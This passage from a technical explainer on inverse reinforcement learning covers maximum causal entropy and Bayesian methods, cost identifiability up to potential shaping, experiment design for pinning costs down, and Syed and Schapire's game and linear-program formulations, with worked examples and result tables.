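the model's feature expectations minus the expert's. With rewards the sign flips, and the gradient is the expert's features minus the model's. In the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, this difference was itself the cost for one round. Here it is a correction that accumulates. If the model spends too much time on local roads, their cost rises a little, and the corrections stop when the features match. The function has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit. Because the features then match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies, this time to a single policy that randomises its choices.

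There are too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, adding up $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all the ways to continue from each state. An action's probability is its share of that sum. A forward pass then computes how often the model visits each state, which gives the model's feature expectations.

The table compares this rule with maximum margin planning for the commuter. Each entry is the amount by which route B costs more than route A.

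| Days on route A | Margin, plain penalty | Margin, squared penalty | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 70 of 100 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 99 of 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

The maximum entropy costs reproduce the commuter's frequencies exactly, because the gap between them is the logarithm of the odds. If the commuter took A on all 100 days, the gap would have to be infinite. No finite bonus gives an exact match in the three-road example either, where the expert divides trips evenly between A and B and never takes C. A bonus of 5 on both A and B still leaves C with 0.3% of the trips. Ziebart and colleagues cite a remedy that keeps the weights finite by requiring only an approximate match, which is equivalent to penalising the weights' absolute size.

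### Why random environments need causal entropy

When actions have random results, the entropy of a whole trajectory comes from both the agent's choices and the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. In a one-step task, an action that leads to either of two states with equal chance would earn a bonus of $\log 2$, so the agent would choose it twice as often as a predictable action with the same expected cost.

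The 2008 paper used an approximation for random environments that can be much further off. It weights each path by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ times the probability of its random transitions. Suppose a safe action always leads to a cost of 5, while a gamble leads to 0 or 10 with equal chance. The safe action gets a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, and the gamble gets half of $e^{0}+e^{-10}$, or 0.5. The model therefore predicts the gamble 98.7% of the time, and would do so even if the bad outcome cost a million. If an expert was indifferent between the two, a learner using this model would wrongly add cost to the gamble's features. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for their road network, where a turn always leads to the same street.

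Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, three of the four authors of the 2008 paper, replaced total entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows at the time:

$$H_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Maximising $H_c$ while matching the expert's feature expectations gives a policy of the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)},\quad Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\quad V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}.$$

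The formulas now take an ordinary average of the future cost $V(s')$ over next states. The safe action and the gamble both have a $Q$ of 5, so the agent picks each half the time. If the bad outcome cost a million, the agent would almost never gamble. When the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the formulas reduce to the 2008 model.

Rawat and Rust show that these choice probabilities are the same as in the economic models McFadden and Rust developed, if the unseen influences on each choice follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like. Machine-learning researchers usually describe the randomness as error rather than as unseen influences. Researchers cannot tell from choice data alone which interpretation is correct.

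In the two-state example, an expert who picks state 2 on 95% of steps implies a gap $c_1-c_2$ of about 3.3. At 99% the gap is 5.1. The expert's error rate now sets the scale of the cost, which in the linear program came from an arbitrary bound. This works only because the model fixes the amount of noise. If we assumed twice as much, the same behaviour would imply gaps twice as large. Adding the same constant to both costs still leaves the behaviour unchanged, and in general the behaviour determines the cost only up to potential shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) analyses this ambiguity in full.

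### A distribution over costs

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single cost. In their example, the expert keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to one of three states, and it might value any of the three. Their method assigns a probability to every cost instead of choosing one.

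It starts with a prior, which says how plausible each cost is before anyone sees the expert. A uniform prior treats all costs within some bounds alike. A Laplacian prior expects most costs to be near zero, and a beta prior suits tasks with a few valuable goal states. The second ingredient is the likelihood of the expert's choices under each cost,

$$P(a\mid s,c)=\frac{e^{-\alpha Q^*_c(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\alpha Q^*_c(s,a')}},$$

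where $Q^*_c(s,a)$ is the total cost of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the observed choices to give the posterior, the updated distribution over costs.

Suppose we watch the two-state expert choose state 2 ten times out of ten. With $\alpha=1$ and a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for each cost, the posterior mean of the gap is about 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The probability that state 1 has the lower cost is less than 1%. For any given gap, every level of the two costs that fits within the bounds remains equally likely, so the posterior shows that the demonstrations provide no information about the level.

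However, the posterior is only as reliable as the likelihood. A larger gap always makes a correct choice more likely, so a longer perfect record pushes the estimate towards 2, the largest gap the prior allows. The likelihood also depends on $\alpha$ and the gap only through their product, so a careful expert with weak preferences can look the same in the data as a careless one with strong preferences.

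Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's linear program finds the most probable cost under a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. The match is exact if the likelihood grows exponentially with the gap to the next-best action, but not with the likelihood above. In the two-state example, given one correct choice in each state, $\alpha=1$ and a penalty of 0.5, the most probable gap is 1.06, while the linear program returns 2. Both rules favour costs that are mostly zero, which is a poor assumption for a task like driving, where nearly every moment involves some trade-off.

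An apprentice needs only one cost to choose a policy. A policy's expected cost is linear in $c$, so averaging it over the posterior gives the policy's expected cost under the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the best policy under this uncertainty is the one optimal for the mean cost. They prefer the mean to the most probable cost because the posterior often has several separate peaks.

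The Bayesian method estimates the mean by taking a random walk through the space of costs that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The walk tracks the current optimal policy and revises it only when a step makes another policy better. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts, the method recovered both costs and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's linear program. The test conditions favoured the Bayesian method, because the linear program assumes a perfect expert and the true costs were not sparse. According to Gleave and Toyer, Bayesian IRL is hard to scale and had worked only in fairly simple environments, while maximum causal entropy methods had reached simulated robots with continuous movements.

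Ziebart and colleagues also criticise the likelihood for comparing actions one at a time. If three routes have the same cost and two of them share their first street, the Bayesian likelihood gives each first street half the probability, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. On the taxi data, the action-by-action model predicted at least 90% of the driver's route on 50.4% of trips, compared with 53.0% for maximum entropy. An even split isn't always more sensible, though. If the two routes that share a street differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most drivers would probably treat them as one option.

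### What the designer still has to supply

The two-state example makes it possible to compare the rules directly. The true gap between the costs is 1.

| Rule | What the designer chooses | Gap $c_1-c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Penalty and bound on costs | 2 if the penalty is below 2, and 0 if it is above |
| Maximum margin planning | Loss function and price of violations | 1 if each visit to state 1 counts as a loss of 1 |
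| Maximum causal entropy | Features and amount of noise | 3.3 for an expert who is right 95% of the time, with no finite value for a perfect one |
| Bayesian | Prior and confidence in the expert | 1.25 on average after ten correct choices |

Maximum margin planning gives the correct cost difference only because of the loss used in this example, and doubling the loss would double the difference. All four rules correctly give state 2 the lower cost, except the linear program when its penalty is high. The size of the difference depends largely on the designer's choices.

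*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound on the excess error of the entropy-based estimate that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, so halving the bound takes twice as much data. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which required four times as much. If the expert does not choose as the model assumes, the learner approaches the best available approximation at the same $1/n$ rate. When the expert does fit the model and the environment has no randomness, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

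The same paper finds that behavioural cloning can achieve this rate too, if a policy with equally few parameters can describe the expert. IRL has the statistical advantage when the cost is simple and the policy is complicated. When the environment is random, choosing the cost that makes the recorded actions most likely is no longer a convex problem, so an algorithm may get stuck at a poor solution. Matching feature expectations remains convex but may need more demonstrations. Nobody yet knows whether one algorithm can both run fast and use as little data as possible, even in small finite MDPs.

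Maximum causal entropy IRL normally requires the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method, GLADIUS, that instead trains two neural networks on recorded transitions. If the networks can represent the right functions, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T + 1/N, where T is the number of training steps and N is the number of samples. The designer must specify the cost of one reference action in every state. If those values are wrong, the method can reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong costs.

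## What extra information pins the cost down, and why it matters when the environment changes

Under the maximum causal entropy model, optimising any cost that explains the expert's policy recovers that policy, so the choice of cost matters only when the environment changes. Two costs that fit the demonstrations equally well can then lead to opposite actions.

### The identification theorem

In this model, the expert's choice probabilities are $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the cost of the action plus the discounted expected $V$ of the next state. Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives the cost:

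$$c(s,a)=-\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The first term depends only on the expert's policy, which we can observe. The rest is potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential. Equivalently, the reward is the log-probability of the action plus a shaping term.

Cao and colleagues proved that any potential fits. Pick any function $v$ of the state, use it in place of $V$ to define a cost, and put that cost into the soft Bellman equation, $V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}$:

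$$-\log\sum_a e^{-c(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')}=-\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)e^{-v(s)}=v(s).$$

So $v$ solves the equation. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, that solution is unique, so $v$ is the expert's value function under the new cost, and the choice rule gives back $\pi$. The argument requires every action to have positive probability, which the model guarantees.

On the 128 by 128 grid, this expert's policy leaves only 16,384 adjustable numbers, one per state, because we can infer how costly each mistake is from how often the expert makes it. An exactly optimal expert left as many adjustable numbers as there are costs.

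The simplest choice is $v=0$, which makes the cost $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this cost can replace the true one when comparing policies. In the two-state example, where the true costs are 0 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, the model's expert chooses state 2 on 71% of steps. The replacement cost is therefore 0.34 for choosing state 2 and 1.24 for choosing state 1. Starting from state 1, the total cost is 3.4 for always choosing state 2 and 12.4 for always choosing state 1. The difference of 9 is the same as under the true costs, because a potential adds the same amount to every policy's total.

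Some changes to the environment therefore don't affect whether the costs that fit the expert agree in their predictions. If a city closes a road or introduces a toll of known size, the transition probabilities for the remaining choices and the discount factor stay the same, so the shaping terms still cancel and all these costs give the same prediction. Their predictions can differ if those probabilities or the discount factor change.

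### Swapping the buttons

Suppose the two-state agent acts by pressing a button marked "stay" or "switch", and the learner stores the cost as a table indexed by state and button. With the same potential of 10 on state 2 as before, "stay" costs 0 in both states, and "switch" costs −9 in state 1 and 9 in state 2. The right policy is still optimal under these costs.

Now the "stay" and "switch" buttons swap effects. In state 1, "switch" keeps the agent where it is but still has a learned cost of −9. The agent therefore presses it forever, which earns a reward of 9 a step under the learned cost and 0 under the true cost. It should press "stay", which now leads to state 2, and then "switch" to remain there, for a total true cost of −9. Even an agent that starts in state 2 will leave, because remaining there has a learned cost of 9 a step.

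The −9 reflected the potential of the state the button used to lead to, not the press itself. If the learner had stored the cost by starting state and next state, the swap would have done no harm, because the −9 would have stayed with the move from state 1 to state 2. But in the original environment each button always leads to the same place, so the demonstrations fit a table indexed by button as well as one indexed by next state.

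The stand-in cost $-\log\pi$ fails too. Its value function is zero under any transition probabilities, so an agent that follows the entropy model will press the same buttons at the same rates after the swap. Learning this cost therefore gives the same result as behavioural cloning. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976, and Rawat and Rust cite it in favour of models like the Danish car tax model.

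### Fixing the cost of one action

The usual remedy in economics, which GLADIUS also relies on, is to specify the cost of one action in every state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the proof. Suppose the reference action $a_s$ in state $s$ has a cost of 0. The identification formula for that action then becomes

$$V(s)=\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s').$$

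This is a linear equation for $V$ with exactly one solution. Once we know $V$, the same formula gives the cost of every other action. If the known cost is not 0, we add it to the right-hand side.

The table applies different assumptions to the same expert, who chooses state 2 on 71% of steps. The last column shows where a cost-minimising agent settles after the buttons are swapped.

| Assumption | "Stay" in 1 | "Switch" in 1 | "Stay" in 2 | "Switch" in 2 | Settles in |
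|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The potential $v$ is zero | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.24 | State 1 |
| "Stay" costs 0 in both states | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 | State 1 |
| "Switch" costs 0 in both states | 0.47 | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | State 1 |
| "Stay" costs 0 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | State 2 |
| Only the state matters, and state 1 costs 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | State 2 |

Setting the cost of "stay" to zero produces exactly the cost that failed above. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is right for the original environment, where each policy in the model has a cost of this form that fits it. But for the same reason, we can never tell from the expert's behaviour that the assumption is wrong, and after the swap it makes the agent settle in the wrong state.

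The remedy identifies the true cost only when the specified values are correct. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the reference action was replacing the engine, and a researcher can look up the price of a new engine. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option, such as buying nothing, may reasonably have a reward of zero. They also let the researcher fix the average reward under a reference policy in each state instead of the reward of a single action.

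### Costs that depend only on the state

If the cost depends only on the state, it is the same for any two actions $a$ and $b$, and subtracting their identification formulas removes it:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,b)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s').$$

The expert now prefers one action to another only because of where it leads, so the choice probabilities carry information about $V$. In the two-state example, the log-odds of choosing state 2 are 0.9, which gives $V(1)-V(2)=1$ and a cost difference of 1. This cost difference is correct both before and after the swap.

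This assumption can conflict with the data, unlike a normalisation. If the cost depends only on the state, the two-state expert must choose state 2 equally often from either state. If the rates were 71% from state 1 and 90% from state 2, no such cost would fit. For cases like this, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the potential that makes the cost depend as little as possible on the action.

They also give the exact condition under which this assumption identifies the cost up to a constant. A function of the state must be constant if its expected value at the next step does not depend on the action, whatever the current state. When transitions are deterministic, this can be checked more simply by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The cost is identified up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states, directly or through others.

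A commuter who always alternates between mornings and evenings fails this test. With $\gamma=0.9$, we could add 0.9 to the cost of every morning and subtract 1 from the cost of every evening without changing the commuter's behaviour. The difference would matter if the commuter became able to skip mornings.

Adversarial IRL, a method from 2017, trains a classifier to tell the expert from the learner and splits its score into a reward and a potential. Kang proves that the reward part is correct up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the links connect every state, and training reaches its exact solution. If the reward part can also depend on the action, the original ambiguity returns. Many real costs depend on the action, such as the discomfort of hard braking, although a designer can sometimes add the missing information to the state.

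Knowing the features also restricts the cost. By the theorem, two sets of weights predict the same behaviour only if the difference between their costs is a shaping term. In Abbeel and Ng's car simulation, the five features that recorded the car's lane or roadside position always add up to 1, so raising all five weights equally adds a constant to the cost. No demonstration could reveal that change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the undetectable changes to the weights are the same whatever the expert's weights are, so a designer who knows the environment can look for them before collecting demonstrations.

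### A second environment, a second discount factor or a deadline

If the expert acts in two environments with the same cost, that cost has to fit both policies. Let the second environment have transition probabilities $\tilde P$ and discount factor $\tilde\gamma$. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

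is possible only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. For such a pair, either the two policies determine the cost up to a constant or no single cost explains both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: the cost stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward.

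Swapping the buttons gives a value-distinguishing pair. After the swap, the expert presses the opposite buttons and still chooses state 2 on 71% of steps. Under the shaped cost, the expert would press "switch" in state 1 almost every time. If we can watch the expert again after the swap, we can see that the shaped cost is wrong and use the new observations to correct it.

Changing only the discount factor can be enough to pin the cost down. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this and sets of three environments as separate cases. In the two-state example, an impatient expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would move from state 1 to state 2 62% of the time under the true cost, but 99% of the time under the shaped one. The agent's actions must still have varied effects, because if neither button did anything, changing the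 discount factor would not reveal what the expert wanted.

The two situations should also be clearly different. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear equations may be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the cost. In the two-state example, errors in comparing the policies are divided by the difference between the discount factors. The error in the potential can be 2.5 times the error in the comparison when the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and 100 times when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

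The theorem assumes that we know both discount factors and that the cost is the same in both cases. Two people who differ in patience may also differ in what they want, so watching one person in two environments is probably safer. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because learning it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

A known deadline can replace a second environment, provided the cost stays the same over time. On the last step, only the immediate cost matters. If there is no cost after the deadline, the two-state expert has no reason to prefer either button on that step and presses each half the time. One step earlier, the expert again chooses state 2 with 71% probability. Under the shaped cost, an expert in state 1 would press "switch" on the last step more than 99.9% of the time.

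For this to work in general, Cao and colleagues require the final payoff to be known and every state to be reachable in the same number of steps. If there are $N$ states, different sequences of actions must also produce $N$ linearly independent patterns of expected discounted visits to those states.

### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design the environments. They assume that the cost depends only on the state and that the expert is exactly optimal, so the learner has no mistakes to learn from. If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, the procedure is as follows.

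1. Pair up the states and let the expert either stay or move to the partner state. The choice shows which of the two is cheaper.
2. Pair up the winners and repeat until one state remains, which is the cheapest. Find the most expensive state in the same way.
3. Turn these two states into traps. In every other state, let the expert either stay for ever or take a gamble that leads to the most expensive state with probability $\alpha$ and to the cheapest otherwise.
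4. Adjust $\alpha$ separately for each state by binary search until the expert is indifferent. That $\alpha$ is the state's cost on a scale where the cheapest state costs 0 and the most expensive costs 1.

Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For the grid's 16,384 states, it takes 28 experiments to find the two extremes and 10 more to find every other cost to within a thousandth of the scale. The method assumes that the cost isn't the same everywhere.

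Amin and Singh treat the missing scale and constant as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. That is reasonable if only the transitions change. But if someone adds a toll, the learner has to know how large it is compared with the other costs, and these experiments don't determine that.

These experiments may require a mouse to jump instantly from one corner of a maze to another, which an experimenter usually can't arrange. Amin and Singh therefore also consider choosing from a limited set of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining costs. It rules out nearly as large a share as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

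They tested this on 10 by 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of at least 1,000 combinations of maze and settings had an error above 5 in some cell. It is often impossible to tell from a single maze whether the agent likes a cell or merely passes through it on the way to a better one. Moving the walls can distinguish these cases and reveal how far the agent will go for each reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work, with the aim of generalising to new tasks instead of imitating the expert in the environments shown.

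### Assuming that the cost is simple

The ambiguity is worse when the cost can change over time, because each step can have its own potential. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) try assuming either that such rewards rarely change or that they combine a small number of unknown features.

For the first, their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It extends each period of constant reward for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, then begins a new period. They prove that this gives the fewest possible reward changes. In tests on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps and five changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the expert's exact policy. With recorded trajectories, it needed 8 million to do the same. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

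The second assumption means that the matrix of rewards over time has low rank, so all its columns are combinations of a few of them. Minimising rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimised a convex substitute. They learned rewards from an exact policy on an open grid, then used them to plan on two other grids, one with added walls and one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The table shows how well each resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true rewards. Scores closer to zero are better.

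| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank rewards | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a constant reward from maximum entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The constant reward did worse than reusing the old policy, even though the method that produced it had the true features. A constant reward could not represent an agent whose goals shifted between home and water. The low-rank assumption helped because it was true of this agent.

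Preferring simple rewards identifies the true reward only if it is simple and no other equally simple reward fits. Otherwise, the preference is another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The switching algorithm never returns more changes than occurred, so if a history with fewer changes also explains the policy, the algorithm will return that one.

### Keeping the whole set

A learner could also keep every cost that fits and check whether they all lead to the same behaviour in the new environment. In the two-state example, after the swap, the agent should settle in state 2 if the potential is less than 0.5 higher on state 2 than on state 1, and in state 1 if it is more than 0.5 higher. Both kinds of cost fit the original policy perfectly. A designer who found this disagreement could ask the expert what to do instead of sending the agent to state 1 for ever.

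Metelli and colleagues showed that the number of queries needed to estimate the set grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of states. For the 128 by 128 grid, that square is about 268 million. Knowing the features does not remove the need to check every state.

Lazzati and colleagues propose grading costs by the expert's loss. This can take far less data, but the grade applies only to the environment where the expert acted. If the expert always goes to state 2 and stays there, the shaped cost gets the best possible grade, a loss of zero, but it still fails when the buttons are swapped.

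## Replacing repeated planning with a game, a linear program or a convex program

Most of the methods so far solve a full MDP every time they revise the cost. Junca and Leiva criticise maximum margin planning, Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL for this, and the criticism also applies to Abbeel and Ng's loop.

Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, estimates the future cost from every state and improves these estimates in repeated sweeps. Each sweep updates every state's estimate from those of the states that might come next. On the 128 by 128 grid with four actions, one sweep takes about 1.1 billion multiplications if any state can follow any other. With $\gamma=0.99$, each sweep is only guaranteed to remove 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 can take about 690 sweeps. These sweeps find the best policy for just one provisional cost, which the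 algorithm then replaces. The learner must also compute that policy's feature expectations. By the worst-case estimates in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, computing them one at a time for 64 features takes 16 times as long as finding the policy.

### A game against the unknown weights

Syed and Schapire kept the loop, but their algorithm needs fewer rounds when there are many features. They also assumed that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. We can then flip the signs of the good features so that more of any feature is worse. For example, collisions stay as they are, and speed is replaced by its negative. The true cost is $w^*\cdot\phi$, where the unknown weights $w^*$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and each feature lies between −1 and 1.

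They treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner picks a mixed policy $\psi$, and an adversary picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert:

$$\min_\psi\ \max_{w\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1}\ w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

If the adversary had to choose its weights first, the learner could plan for them and do at least as well as the expert. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can guarantee the same result in a game like this when it commits to a policy before the adversary responds. Some mixed policy must therefore do at least as well as the expert under every allowed set of weights.

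A linear program can solve small games, but this game's matrix has a column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many to list. Syed and Schapire instead used a multiplicative-weights algorithm that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games.

1. Give all $k$ features equal weight.
2. Solve the MDP with the current weights to get a policy $\pi_t$, and compute its feature expectations.
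3. Multiply each feature's weight by
$$\Big(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}\Big)^{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i(\pi_t)-\hat\mu_{E,i})/4},$$
where $T$ is the planned number of rounds, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After $T$ rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of the $T$ policies with equal probability.

Each round raises the cost of collisions if the latest policy collides more often than the expert, and lowers it if the policy collides less often. With 64 features and 17,000 rounds, no weight changes by more than about 1% per round before rescaling. Choosing the final mixture needs no optimisation, whereas Abbeel and Ng's projection version uses a quadratic program to choose its mixture.

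In each round, the solver's policy costs no more than the expert's under the current weights, because the solver could have reproduced the expert's behaviour. Multiplicative updates guarantee that the adversary does nearly as well, on average over all rounds, as if it had put all its weight on the best single feature from the start, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. The mixture therefore exceeds the expert's total by at most this shortfall on every feature, and so on every weighted average of the features, including the true cost.

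The number of rounds therefore grows with $\log k$, compared with $k\log k$ in Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1. For 64 features and a scaled accuracy of 0.1, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 17,000 rounds, and Theorem 1 gives 56,000. But Zahavy and colleagues later applied a sharper analysis to the projection version, which lowered its bound to 6,400. At this accuracy, the game has the lower bound only when there are more than about 220 features. With 65,536 features, one for each state-action pair on the grid, the bounds are about 45,000 rounds for the game and 6.6 million for the projection version.

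The game's guarantee is also one-sided. If $v$ is the margin by which the best mixed policy beats the expert under the worst weights, then

$$J_{c^*}(\psi)\le J_{c^*}(\pi_E)-v+\epsilon,\qquad v\ge 0.$$

The learner can be at most $\epsilon$ worse than the expert, but nothing stops it from being much better.

### A fourth road

The difference shows if we add a road D with features $(0.7,0.7)$ to the three roads A at $(1,0)$, B at $(0,1)$ and C at $(0,0)$. The expert still divides trips evenly between A and B. Both features are benefits, so under any weights that add up to 1, the expert's cost is −0.5 and D's cost is −0.7, which means the expert should have been taking D.

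Starting from C, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm rewards both features equally in the first round, and the solver returns D. The algorithm then looks for the mixture of C and D closest to the expert. It finds an exact match by taking D on 5/7 of trips and C, the worst road, on the other 2/7, even though always taking D would beat the expert. If it had started from A, it would have matched the expert with an even mixture of A and B without finding D.

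| | A | B | C | D | Feature totals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | $(0.5,0.5)$ | −0.5 |
| Feature matching from C | 0% | 0% | 29% | 71% | $(0.5,0.5)$ | −0.5 |
| Game | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $(0.7,0.7)$ | −0.7 |

The game also starts with equal weights, so its solver returns D in the first round too. D beats the expert by 0.2 on both features, so the two weights change by the same factor and stay equal after rescaling. The solver therefore returns D in every round, and the final policy beats the expert by 0.2 whatever the true weights are.

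This result depends on knowing the signs. If the designer is unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend including it twice, once with each sign. In the road example, the adversary could put all its weight on the version that penalises the first feature, making D 0.2 worse than the expert. Duplicating every feature this way forces $v$ to zero, so the learner goes back to imitating the expert. The duplication adds little to the bound on the number of rounds, because doubling $k$ barely changes its logarithm. A designer who is confident but wrong about the signs is worse off. If both features were really harms, always taking D would be 0.2 worse than copying the expert.

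### Good and bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared the game with the projection version in a driving simulator with three features: collisions, leaving the road and speed. They assumed that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One expert always drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The other was the bad expert described earlier, who tried to crash.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
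|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection version | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection version | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner in the game cannot slow down to avoid the fast expert's collisions, because speed might be the only feature with any weight. It has to drive at least as fast as the expert and reduce collisions as far as it can at that speed. The bad expert does so poorly on every feature that the learner can drive faster and avoid every collision.

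The last row comes from running the algorithm without demonstrations, by setting the expert's feature expectations to zero. The learner then looks for the policy that does best under the worst possible weights. By the measures in the table, it behaved the same as the learner that had watched the bad expert, so that learner's improvement seems to have come entirely from the designer's knowledge of the signs. If the bad expert wanted to crash, the apprentice failed at the task.

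Syed and Schapire also sketch a method for unknown transition probabilities. The learner estimates them from the expert's recordings and treats every state-action pair that the expert rarely used as leading to a dead state. This keeps the learner where its model is accurate, but the number of trajectories the guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of states, which is more than 4 trillion for the 128 by 128 grid.

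### One linear program

The game still solves an MDP in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire removed the loop by optimising over occupancy measures instead of policies. The flow constraints, which balance the visits to each state against the arrivals there, are linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$, and so is each feature total. The whole game therefore fits into one linear program:

$$\min_{\rho\ge 0,\ B}\ B\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\phi_i(s,a)-\hat\mu_{E,i}\le B\ \text{ for every feature } i,$$

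together with the flow constraints. $B$ is the learner's largest excess over the expert on any feature. The adversary disappears because the worst weights always put everything on the feature with the largest excess. In the road example, the program returns D with $B=-0.2$.

Dividing each $\rho(s,a)$ by the total visits to $s$ gives an ordinary policy, so no mixture of policies is needed. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the program has 65,537 variables, 16,384 flow constraints and 64 feature constraints. A standard solver's worst-case time grows as the number of variables and constraints to the power 3.5, which is much worse than value iteration, but in practice solvers are usually far faster than this bound.

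Syed, Bowling and Schapire timed the methods on an ordinary desktop computer, using grids like those in Abbeel and Ng's experiment. Each method ran until its policy achieved at least 95% of the expert's reward. The table gives average times in seconds over ten trials. Policy iteration, another standard MDP solver, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

| Grid | Features | Game with value iteration | Game with policy iteration | Linear program |
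|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by 24 | 64 | 14 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 24 by 24 | 576 | 130 | 76 | 1.9 |
| 48 by 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 11 |
| 128 by 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 80 |
| 256 by 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 589 |

The linear program's advantage is greatest when there are many features. On the 24 by 24 grid, using nine times as many features made the game with value iteration nine times slower, even though its bound on the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of features. This is probably because the learner evaluates every feature separately in every round. The linear program needs only one extra constraint per feature, and its running time barely changed. On the largest grid, with 64 features, the linear program was only 2.5 times as fast as the best version of the game.

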